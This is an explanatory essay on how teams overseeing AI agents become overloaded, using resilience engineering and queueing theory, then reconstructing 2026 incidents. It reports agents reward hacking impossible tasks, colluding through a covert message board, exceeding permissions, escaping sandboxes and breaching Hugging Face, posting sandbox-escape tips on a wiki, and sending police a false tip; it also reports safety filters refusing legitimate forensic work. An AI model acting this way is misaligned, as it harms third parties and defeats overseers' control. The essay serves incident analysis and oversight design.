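# How teams overseeing AI agents become overloaded when incidents outpace response

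## Adaptive capacity, saturation and decompensation

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts with the tools it has, and observes the result. Companies already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Agents sometimes take harmful or unauthorised actions, and the companies rely on people to notice, judge and stop those actions. These people, their tools and the rules they work under make up an oversight organisation. An incident is an event that these people need to respond to, whether the harm happened or nearly happened.

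A team overseeing AI agents is overloaded when incidents arrive faster than it can deal with them. This can happen even when the monitors work and the staff are competent, and it is less visible than a failure in which a monitor misses the signs or the person on duty lacks the authority to switch anything off. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, observes that agents can act faster and on a larger scale than their human overseers can follow, and that the activity compounds as the number of agents grows.

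Resilience engineering, which studies how organisations behave near their limits, took shape in the early 2000s after several NASA accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Its researchers have since studied emergency rooms, mission control and the engineers who keep large websites running. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from one of its founders, David Woods of Ohio State University. Adaptive capacity is the potential to change how one works when demands change. Woods's *Resilience is a Verb* stresses that this capacity has to exist before it is needed. Margin, which Woods calls "capacity for maneuver", is the part of adaptive capacity still unused at a given moment.

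### What an oversight organisation does

Suppose a coding agent deletes a live database, as one from Replit did. Someone first has to detect the deletion, which depends on a log that ties each action to an individual copy of the agent, because a company may be running many identical copies at once. Someone then has to triage incidents, sorting them by urgency so that limited attention goes first where it matters most. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and send people the ones that are irreversible, are unfamiliar or reach outside the company.

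The responder then has to diagnose what happened. With a single agent, this can mean reading one log. When several agents hand work to each other, the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across their logs, and sometimes the harm is the combined effect of many steps that were each reasonable. The model's written reasoning helps, but it does not always match the strategy the model acts on.

The responder needs standing authority to halt the agent, withdraw its access to tools or roll back what it did. The agent may also have launched others, which can keep running after an operator shuts down the first. The organisation must notify the agent's owner, anyone the agent harmed and, in some cases, a regulator. Finding the owner can take time if several people's agents share an account.

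Last, someone has to learn from the incident by studying it and changing the system. Reid and colleagues report that data on agent failures remain scarce. Public databases record only harms that have become public, companies have reputations to protect, and the subtler failures that staff find internally are seldom shared with anyone else.

These tasks often compete for the same few people. An engineer reconstructing yesterday's deletion is not watching for new alerts. When the load rises, learning is probably the easiest task to put off, since nobody outside the team notices a skipped review. But skipping reviews leaves the causes of incidents in place, so the team can expect the same incidents again and may have more work later.

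### The theory of graceful extensibility

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility (2018) assumes that resources are always finite and that change continues. Woods uses these assumptions to derive ten propositions about any unit that has to adapt, whether a person, a team or a company. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) sets out all ten, in Woods's three groups, as part of a study of a failed train project.

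Three of the propositions concern the risk of saturation. Every unit has a limit to what it can adapt to because its resources are finite, and some events will exceed that limit because change continues. Every unit therefore needs some way to extend its capacity, or it will eventually run out. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* defines saturation as the state in which responses to current demands exhaust a unit's range of adaptive behaviour. The *risk* of saturation depends on how the remaining margin compares with what current and coming demands will require. A team with half its time free can be at high risk if the incidents on their way would take three times the hours it has left.

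Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses rapidly once events push it past its limit. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch into a different way of working, with new resources and priorities, when a surprise arrives. A surprise is any event that the system's model of the world did not allow for, even a common one. The theory also distinguishes performance near the limit from performance far from it, so a team's long record of handling routine incidents well is weak evidence of how it will cope with an unfamiliar flood of them.

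A second group of three propositions explains why no unit can carry enough margin by itself. Under the two assumptions, any reserve is limited, and change will eventually produce an event that exceeds it. A unit that tried to hold a reserve against everything would have nothing left for its ordinary work, so the extra capacity has to come from neighbouring units. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods gives the example of an emergency room in a mass-casualty event. The emergency room can absorb a good deal alone, but past some point it needs more space, staff from elsewhere in the hospital, and help from the diagnostic centres. Those other units have to recognise that the emergency room is running out of capacity and be ready to act. If they wait for definitive evidence, the problem will have grown by the time they get it.

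Neighbours can shrink a unit's margin as well as extend it. For a team that oversees agents, the neighbours include the engineers who build and deploy them. Those engineers can extend the team's margin by lending someone who knows the system or by pausing a deployment, and can shrink it by launching another thousand agents just before the weekend. Helping takes the helper's time and attention now. Woods defines reciprocity as the willingness to give this help and to trust that the other unit will return the favour, and argues that pressure to meet only one's own targets undermines it.

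The last four propositions describe limits on how well units can do this. Resources that a unit uses for the capacity to stretch are not available for routine efficiency, and vice versa. Every position in a network gives only a partial view, so people have to compare several. Units tend to underestimate demand and overestimate what they can handle, and Woods treats this miscalibration as normal. Skilled adaptation makes the misjudgment worse because it makes the work look easy, and managers under pressure to produce more can then unintentionally cut the resources that the adaptation depended on.

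Moerman and colleagues describe their study as a first attempt to assess the theory empirically. They studied the V250, a high-speed train that entered service between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012 after years of delay. The whole fleet came out of service on 17 January 2013, after one train had lost a base plate to ice and others kept breaking down. The researchers broke the theory's ten propositions into 24 sub-patterns, compared each with inquiry reports, internal memos and other records, and found 21 matches.

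That support is weaker than it sounds. One researcher did all the coding, the study had no successful project for comparison, and almost any failed project would fit a proposition as general as "every unit has limits". The three mismatches are more informative. The records contained no evidence that anyone had tracked margin as a quantity, treated risk as a function of it, or distinguished ordinary capacity from the capacity to stretch. Moerman and colleagues find the first mismatch understandable, since margin is a new parameter that nobody can yet measure. The theory therefore gives managers a vocabulary and good questions, but very little they could use to calculate how close a team is to its limit. Woods (2025), in a talk on AI agents, still lists adapting ahead of saturation among the promising lines of work.

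### Decompensation and the two other patterns of breakdown

In *Incidents*, Woods and Cook describe decompensation as a pattern with two phases. In the first, an automatic response offsets a growing disturbance, and performance looks normal. In the second, the response reaches its limit while the disturbance keeps growing, and performance drops suddenly.

The crash of Comair Flight 3272 is a physical example of this pattern. On 9 January 1997, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120 was descending towards Detroit through icing conditions with the autopilot engaged. A thin, rough layer of ice formed on the wings, possibly too slight for the pilots to see. According to *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, controllers had told the crew to slow to 150 knots and turn left. As the left bank passed 23 degrees, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to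 counter the roll, but the bank kept increasing. Beyond 45 degrees, the stall warning activated and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then rolled rapidly to 140 degrees with its nose dropping and crashed in a field near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the autopilot appeared to be operating normally during the last minutes of the flight. But because the autopilot was flying the aircraft through a series of turns, descents and speed reductions, the pilots might not have noticed that the aircraft's performance was gradually deteriorating. If they had been flying by hand, they would likely have felt the extra force needed on the control wheel to hold the desired bank, and they could have increased speed before losing control. A cockpit warning when the bank first exceeded the autopilot's command limits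 might also have helped.

The effort of holding the aircraft steady was a sign of trouble, but the pilots didn't feel it because the autopilot was doing the work. Teams are similar. In Woods's theory, staying in control takes more work as margin falls, so effort gives an earlier warning than results do. An oversight team whose response times have not changed in three months may still have all the slack it started with, or it may be keeping them steady through late nights and skipped reviews, and a chart of response times would not show which.

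In 2011, Woods and Matthieu Branlat described three patterns of breakdown, including decompensation and working at cross-purposes. In the latter, groups pursue their own goals competently but make it harder for other groups, or for the whole, to succeed. There was a good deal of this in the V250 project. The contractor's main aim was to produce and deliver trains, while the railway operators wanted its help with the defects. The contractor did not share everything it knew about those defects, and the parties had no common plan for what to do if the trains failed. These problems would have put the project in trouble even if everyone had had time to spare.

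The remaining pattern is getting stuck in outdated approaches, in which people keep using a method that used to work while the evidence against it builds up. In the Comair case, the airline's manual instructed pilots to let about half an inch of ice form before inflating the rubber boots that crack it off the wings, because the industry had long believed that inflating them too early would leave a hollow shell of ice that the boots could no longer reach. Between 1989 and 1995, the same type of aircraft had six icing incidents. In April 1996, the manufacturer began advising pilots to inflate the boots at the first sign of ice. Comair thought the new procedure might be unsafe and kept the old one. Tests after the crash found no evidence that the feared shell formed on this aircraft.

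A single accident can fit more than one pattern, and which one an investigator sees depends partly on how far back the investigation goes. Decompensation describes the last minutes of Flight 3272 well. But the probable cause the NTSB named was the regulator's failure, years earlier, to set adequate icing standards and minimum airspeeds and to ensure that US airlines adopted the revised procedure.

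The patterns also call for different remedies. Woods pairs decompensation with skill at anticipation, cross-purposes with skill at synchronising different roles, and outdated approaches with learning before a collapse forces it. A rough way to tell the patterns apart is to ask whether adding capacity earlier would have changed the outcome. In decompensation it would have, at least for a time. When groups are working at cross-purposes, extra people mostly add to the effort on each opposing side, and when the method is outdated, they apply the wrong method faster. A growing backlog of unhandled incidents can accompany any of the three, so it does not by itself establish that overload was the cause.

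### The arithmetic of delay

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why the second phase of decompensation can come on so abruptly even when nobody makes a mistake. Take one responder who handles incidents one at a time. Incidents arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per hour. Handling times vary around an average (the standard model gives them an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones), and the responder can clear μ incidents per hour when constantly busy. Utilisation is λ divided by μ. As long as it stays below 100%, the mean time that an incident spends in the system, from arrival to resolution, is

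W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula follows from the average number of open incidents, which over a long period equals the arrival rate λ times the average time W that each one stays open. A new incident therefore finds λW others ahead of it on average. It waits for those to be handled and then for its own handling, each taking 1/μ hours, so W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to the formula above.

With an average handling time of 20 minutes, μ is three incidents per hour:

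| Utilisation | Incidents arriving per hour | Mean time to clear one | Mean number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 40 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 100 minutes | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 200 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 2.85 | 400 minutes | 19 |

The work takes 20 minutes in every row, and the rest is waiting. Going from 50% to 80% utilisation adds an hour to the wait. Going from 90% to 95%, which means one more incident every six or seven hours, adds more than three hours. At 95%, the responder is idle for an average of three minutes in every hour, but can't use that time to work on incidents that haven't arrived yet.

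The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every incident took exactly 20 minutes, the average wait before handling would halve. Ten such responders sharing one queue at 90% utilisation would clear an incident in about 33 minutes on average, compared with 200 for one responder alone, which illustrates Woods's point about neighbours. The formula also assumes that incidents arrive independently, but agents that share a base model also share blind spots and make correlated errors, as Reid and colleagues note. Their incidents may well come in bursts, which lengthen the queue at any given utilisation.

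If incidents double every quarter while capacity grows by 10% a quarter, a team that starts at 50% utilisation will saturate in about three and a half months. These rates are illustrative. Utilisation after *t* quarters is 0.5 × (2/1.1)^*t*, which reaches 100% when *t* = ln 2 / ln(2/1.1), or about 1.16 quarters.

The date matters less than how little warning the team would get. For the single responder in the table, the mean time to clear an incident starts at 40 minutes and rises to about 50 after one month and just under 75 after two. From those figures, a manager would conclude only that the team is somewhat busier than before. At the end of the third month the mean is 200 minutes, and about two weeks later no stable average exists, because incidents arrive faster than the responder can clear them. By the sixth month six arrive every hour and the responder can clear fewer than four. The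 formula describes a queue that has had time to settle, which takes days near saturation, so the measured delay would trail somewhat behind these numbers and give even less warning.

Under such growth, hiring ahead of demand delays saturation surprisingly little. A team that began with twice the capacity, and so at 25% utilisation, would saturate after about seven months. Each further doubling of the starting capacity would add another three and a half months.

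The formula uses a fixed 20 minutes per incident whatever the load, so it leaves out adaptation, the subject of Woods's theory. When the queue grows, real responders work faster, call in colleagues or look less closely, so the delay stays low for longer than the formula predicts. Some of these adjustments are graceful extensibility, but others keep the queue short only by lowering the quality of judgement, which is harder to see than a long queue.

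### Oversight saturation

By August 2026, guidance on AI agents had named this idea oversight saturation. In their glossary, Reid and colleagues define it as a failure in which "reviewer attention is overwhelmed by agent activity volume". It produces automation bias, which is too much trust in an automated system's output, and consent fatigue, which is the rubber-stamping of repeated requests for approval. They add that oversight can be saturated long before any particular failure slips through.

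This is narrower than saturation in Woods's sense. It concerns only the attention of people who review agents' actions, while an oversight organisation can also run out of diagnosticians or people with the authority to stop a system. But it does capture the hidden phase well. A reviewer who skims each request clears more of them per hour, so μ rises and the queue gets shorter even as the reviews lose their value. Reid and colleagues therefore propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, above which the company must slow the flow of requests, pause low-priority agents or add people. They would judge whether reviewers are near that maximum by tracking the age of the approval queue and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

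## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hundreds of agents took part over several days. People at OpenAI had noticed agents misbehaving three times in about six weeks before the break-in. Nobody stopped the agents the first two times, and after the third, OpenAI restarted its tests within two days. These earlier incidents suggest that the case was not simply one of oversight saturation, despite its scale.

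The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent gets a description of a software flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. The sandboxes shared one service, a copy of a program called Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages. Agents used this service as a message board and later as a route to the internet.

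### Warnings before the intrusion

An agent in a training run left the first message on 12 May, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The agent lacked a file that its task needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was or whom it told.

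Nobody followed up the incident in May, and training continued, which made the later problem worse. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent research model that could read what earlier agents had left in Artifactory. The May incident became part of what this model learned, and the model later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on.

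On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which will accept a connection. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. This diagnosis was correct but incomplete. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

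OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A plausible one is that a test of hacking skill produces alerts that look like hacking, so a responder would expect to see something roughly like a port sweep. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory a day earlier. The agents kept those rights for another week.

This phase ended late on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. During the recovery the next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had exploited. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after the incident opened.

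The work was quick, but the leaders in charge of it either did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant, although the responders of 27 June had described it. Rebuilding Artifactory unintentionally erased the board, and with it the most visible evidence of the agents' cooperation, before anyone had decided what to do about it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC and had a new message board by that afternoon.

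### The intrusion

The best count of what followed comes from three outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the persistent research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

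So many agents misbehaved together because they faced the same obstacle. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these are probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for a way to cheat, and they had found a general method within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026). They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

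The people overseeing the agents faced groups of related incidents, whereas the simple queueing formula assumes that incidents arrive one by one and independently. Agents with the same model and the same impossible task went wrong in the same way, then shared each discovery through the board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face machine to reveal private data. After another agent repeated the method and posted it, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in.

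The first agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC that day. In under 13 hours, the agents went from that machine to administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face already used AI to cope with the volume of its security signals. A language model in its system separates real trouble from daily noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), this system found the intrusion by correlating signals from several sources.

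However, the system did not page the on-call staff. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the longer timeline that Hugging Face released later that month, says that the AI combined the signals but underrated their severity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* concludes from the same timeline that the signals were never combined while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's own account and TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* both support ZenML's reading. A company whose system underrates severity needs to change when the system pages a person, while a company whose system fails to combine signals needs a better way to connect them. On either reading, the failure happened before the incident reached a responder's queue.

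Severity was hard to judge from the evidence. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that each early probe was too weak on its own to cross the thresholds for escalation. The agents' few successful attempts were mixed in with thousands that failed.

Hugging Face's security team found how the agents had got in, closed that route and cut off their access. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about two and a half days after they first extracted private data. The attack had already shrunk by then, for a reason unrelated to Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but they don't know what it was. If those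 agents had kept running, Hugging Face's responders might have faced a larger and better organised attack on the 12th and 13th.

### Reconstructing the attack

The responders then had to find out what the agents had done. The company's summary, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, lists about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters. By noze's breakdown, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. One person spending a minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need more than seven working weeks to review them. Some of the material was also misleading because, according to SANS, the logs contained the agents' own monologues and pieces of test code that looked like malicious software.

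Hugging Face gave the job to its own AI agents, which did in hours what the company estimates would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, which ZenML identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but their safety filters blocked the work because analysing an attack means submitting the attacker's commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. With its help, the team decoded files that the attacking agents had disguised and found about four times as many stolen credentials as a simple search of the logs had.

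Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident. This advice illustrates Woods's point that adaptive capacity has to exist before anyone needs it. Hugging Face could improvise because it had the hardware and expertise to run a large model. A company without these would have had the logs but no model that would analyze them.

The METR and Redwood investigators had the same difficulty on a larger scale. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to have AI agents read the transcripts, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described a clearly deceptive act without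 making clear that it was deceptive. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Using AI let three people cover far more material than they could have read themselves, but their progress was then limited by how fast they could check its analysis.

### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose model had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

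The alert that finally set off OpenAI's investigation came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. A security tool had flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, involving accounts connected with Artifactory. The agents carried on while responders investigated. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved its task in the intended way. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

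In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. The files they had preserved included Hugging Face credentials, so they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its records of the attack included the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

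In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the agents' actions inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, but OpenAI connected them to the break-in by talking to the victim, a week after the break-in had ended.

The intervals show how much the two sides differed in speed. Most are based on times in OpenAI's technical report, but the time the intrusion ended comes from Hugging Face's timeline.

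| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| **Agents** | |
| From the rebuilt Artifactory going online to renewed internet access | 47 hours |
| From first private data to first command on a Hugging Face machine | 11.5 hours |
| From one machine to administrator access across several clusters | under 13 hours |
| **Hugging Face** | |
| From first private data to the agents' last recorded action | 2.4 days |
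| **OpenAI** | |
| From the late-May observation to stopping the runs on 19 July | about 54 days |
| From the 27 June alert to stopping the runs | 22 days |
| From the end of the intrusion to the 19 July alert | just under 6 days |
| From the 19 July alert to stopping the first runs | 5.6 hours |

Shutting everything down took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down, but they then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The wider review also found that OpenAI's models had accessed a few outside accounts during other evaluations.

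### Saturation and the other explanations

OpenAI's responders seem to have still had some spare capacity, and speed alone doesn't show that they were saturated. They investigated the alert of 27 June and understood a good part of it. On 5 July they found a serious compromise and rebuilt the affected service the same night. OpenAI doesn't describe alerts waiting in a queue or responders too busy to investigate, which would be the usual signs of saturation.

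More capacity probably wouldn't have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders had no reason to stop the run, and a second engineer working from the same guidance would most likely have given the same advice.

The lack of monitoring explains more. OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. It would have had plenty to find there. For example, one agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. But better monitoring would only have given OpenAI more information, and people there had not acted on what they already knew.

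That knowledge was scattered. A team had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call responders had seen it again on 27 June. The leaders who handled the outage a week later either hadn't heard about it or hadn't grasped its importance. Any one of these events alone might have looked like an oddity in a test or a bug in a third-party program, but together they showed that agents kept finding each other and looking for a way onto the internet. Woods's theory predicts partial views like these, but OpenAI seems to have had no reliable way to compare them.

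Responders also treated the agents' behaviour as a fault in Artifactory. They patched the flaws they had found, and then the same kinds of agents went back to the same impossible tasks. This resembles what Woods and Branlat call getting stuck in outdated approaches. Patching and restarting is good practice for an ordinary software flaw, but here the flaw was only the means the agents used, and they found another within a day of the restart. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident.

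There is less evidence that a lack of authority was a problem. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. But it reports no case of somebody who wanted to stop the agents and lacked the power to do so. The advice of 27 June seems more likely to reflect a misjudgement of the danger than a responder's lack of authority.

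Saturation still can't be ruled out, because OpenAI has not published how many alerts its on-call staff received in June, how many were false or how many people were on duty, and METR and Redwood agreed to leave the company's response process out of their investigation. If responders were dismissing dozens of alerts a week from hacking tests, they may have learned to dismiss them quickly, which would have kept the queue short even if they were saturated. Weekend staffing may also have contributed, since the alert of 27 June, the outage, the worst of the intrusion and the alert of 19 July all fell on weekends. Neither company blames weekend staffing, but Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

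The morning of 19 July is the clearest case of people being too slow. The problem may have been the time spent handling the incident, more than any wait in a queue. Five and a half hours might be a reasonable time for investigating an ambiguous alert about a human intruder, but the agents needed less than three to reach OpenAI's stored secrets. Even a team with plenty of idle time can respond too late to an incident that develops faster than one person can understand it. Extra staff help only if they shorten the investigation, or if someone is willing to stop the agents before the investigation is finished.

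### The remedies

OpenAI has addressed the problem of speed most directly by changing how staff respond to the most severe alerts. Its monitors now page safety, security and research staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Previously, responders needed a reason beyond such uncertainty to stop a run.

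If the rule had applied on 19 July, the agents would have stopped by about 12:33, more than two hours before they read the 956 secrets. Its effect on 27 June is harder to guess, because the responders knew that the alert was real but could still have classed a port sweep as normal behaviour for a hacking test and let it run. The rule's effect depends heavily on which alerts count as severe. OpenAI is drawing up escalation triggers that include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the message board should have counted as severe under those. The rule also needs qualified people who are reachable at all hours. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

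OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by reward). For its more advanced Astra-class models, it requires this monitoring for all tool use. OpenAI estimates that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

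The estimate is believable, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but it was made with hindsight. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch these specific behaviours while investigating them, and it has not published their false alarm rate. Frequent false alarms could weaken the pause rule by overloading the people on call, or by teaching them to spend their 30 minutes looking for an excuse to dismiss the page. A day's warning would also do little good without the pause rule, since OpenAI had a relevant alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

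Some of the other changes would reduce the number of incidents that reach people. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that giving the models the instructions and software setup of its ChatGPT product could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It is also training models to stop and ask when a task appears broken, which addresses the underlying cause of this incident. Other measures make alerts easier to judge. OpenAI is adding decoys that no legitimate program would need to access, so an alert from one needs very little triage. SANS recommends fake credentials and systems for the same purpose.

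Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI went beyond such controls by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moving staff to security, safety and alignment. On 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under the new rules, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. In resilience engineering terms, the pause was load shedding, which means deliberately refusing some work so that people can handle the rest. OpenAI combined it with help from neighbouring teams. The company says its response brought significant cost and delays to its frontier research.

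## AI incidents discovered or reported months late

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in about a week after it ended. Other incidents in 2026 took months to be discovered or reported. In each case, the company running the agents took time to notice the incident, then more time to tell anyone. The evidence mostly points to causes other than overload, though an overloaded team might be slow at both steps because searching old records and writing reports are easy to put off.

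| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Notice to those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | By 21 June (inferred) | Unclear | 4 September |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September | September or later |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
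| Three intrusions by Claude during cyber tests | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| A fourth such intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

OpenAI's agents, working on timed web-search tasks, passed each other answers through DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. Some posts explained how to get out of a sandbox. A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them, and backup pages then appeared.

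OpenAI has not said when it found out. The date in the table is inferred from the wiki's records, which first show visits from OpenAI's San Francisco network on 21 June, with browsing that looked like a person's. The editing stopped the next day. The length of the episode is also uncertain. SiliconANGLE's dates give about four weeks of posts on DSEwiki, while *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives roughly two months. Willison traces the agents' first test edits, on another wiki, to 11 May.

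In June, an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal, which holds data from Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These dates don't show whether OpenAI was slow to find the breach or slow to report it.

### Incidents nobody was looking for

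Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can hack. In some tests, it asked the models to break into a fictional company's machines and told them they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. One model stole credentials from a real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. Another published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

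According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. They involved six runs, about one in 23,500.

Some of the evidence had been in the records since April, and finding it took a day. A backlog is a poor explanation for the delay, because Anthropic describes no earlier alert that was waiting for someone's attention. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. None of the three victim organisations raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion.

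The quick search was also incomplete, because the AI agents Anthropic used to look for transcripts of tests with possible internet access missed a set of them. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth intrusion, from January. The intrusion had gone unnoticed for more than six months, including the first weeks of the search.

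Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these, which would have taken one person about 80 working years at a minute per transcript. The search found the same four intrusions, a partial check on its accuracy, and no others as serious.

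Companies can now search records on this scale, so having too few people to read them is a weaker excuse for not searching. OpenAI also widened its investigation after the Hugging Face incident, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*. OpenAI did not disclose how many records it searched in its public statement on the wiki.

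### The false tip and the order of the search

The Philadelphia incident is closer to a backlog. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

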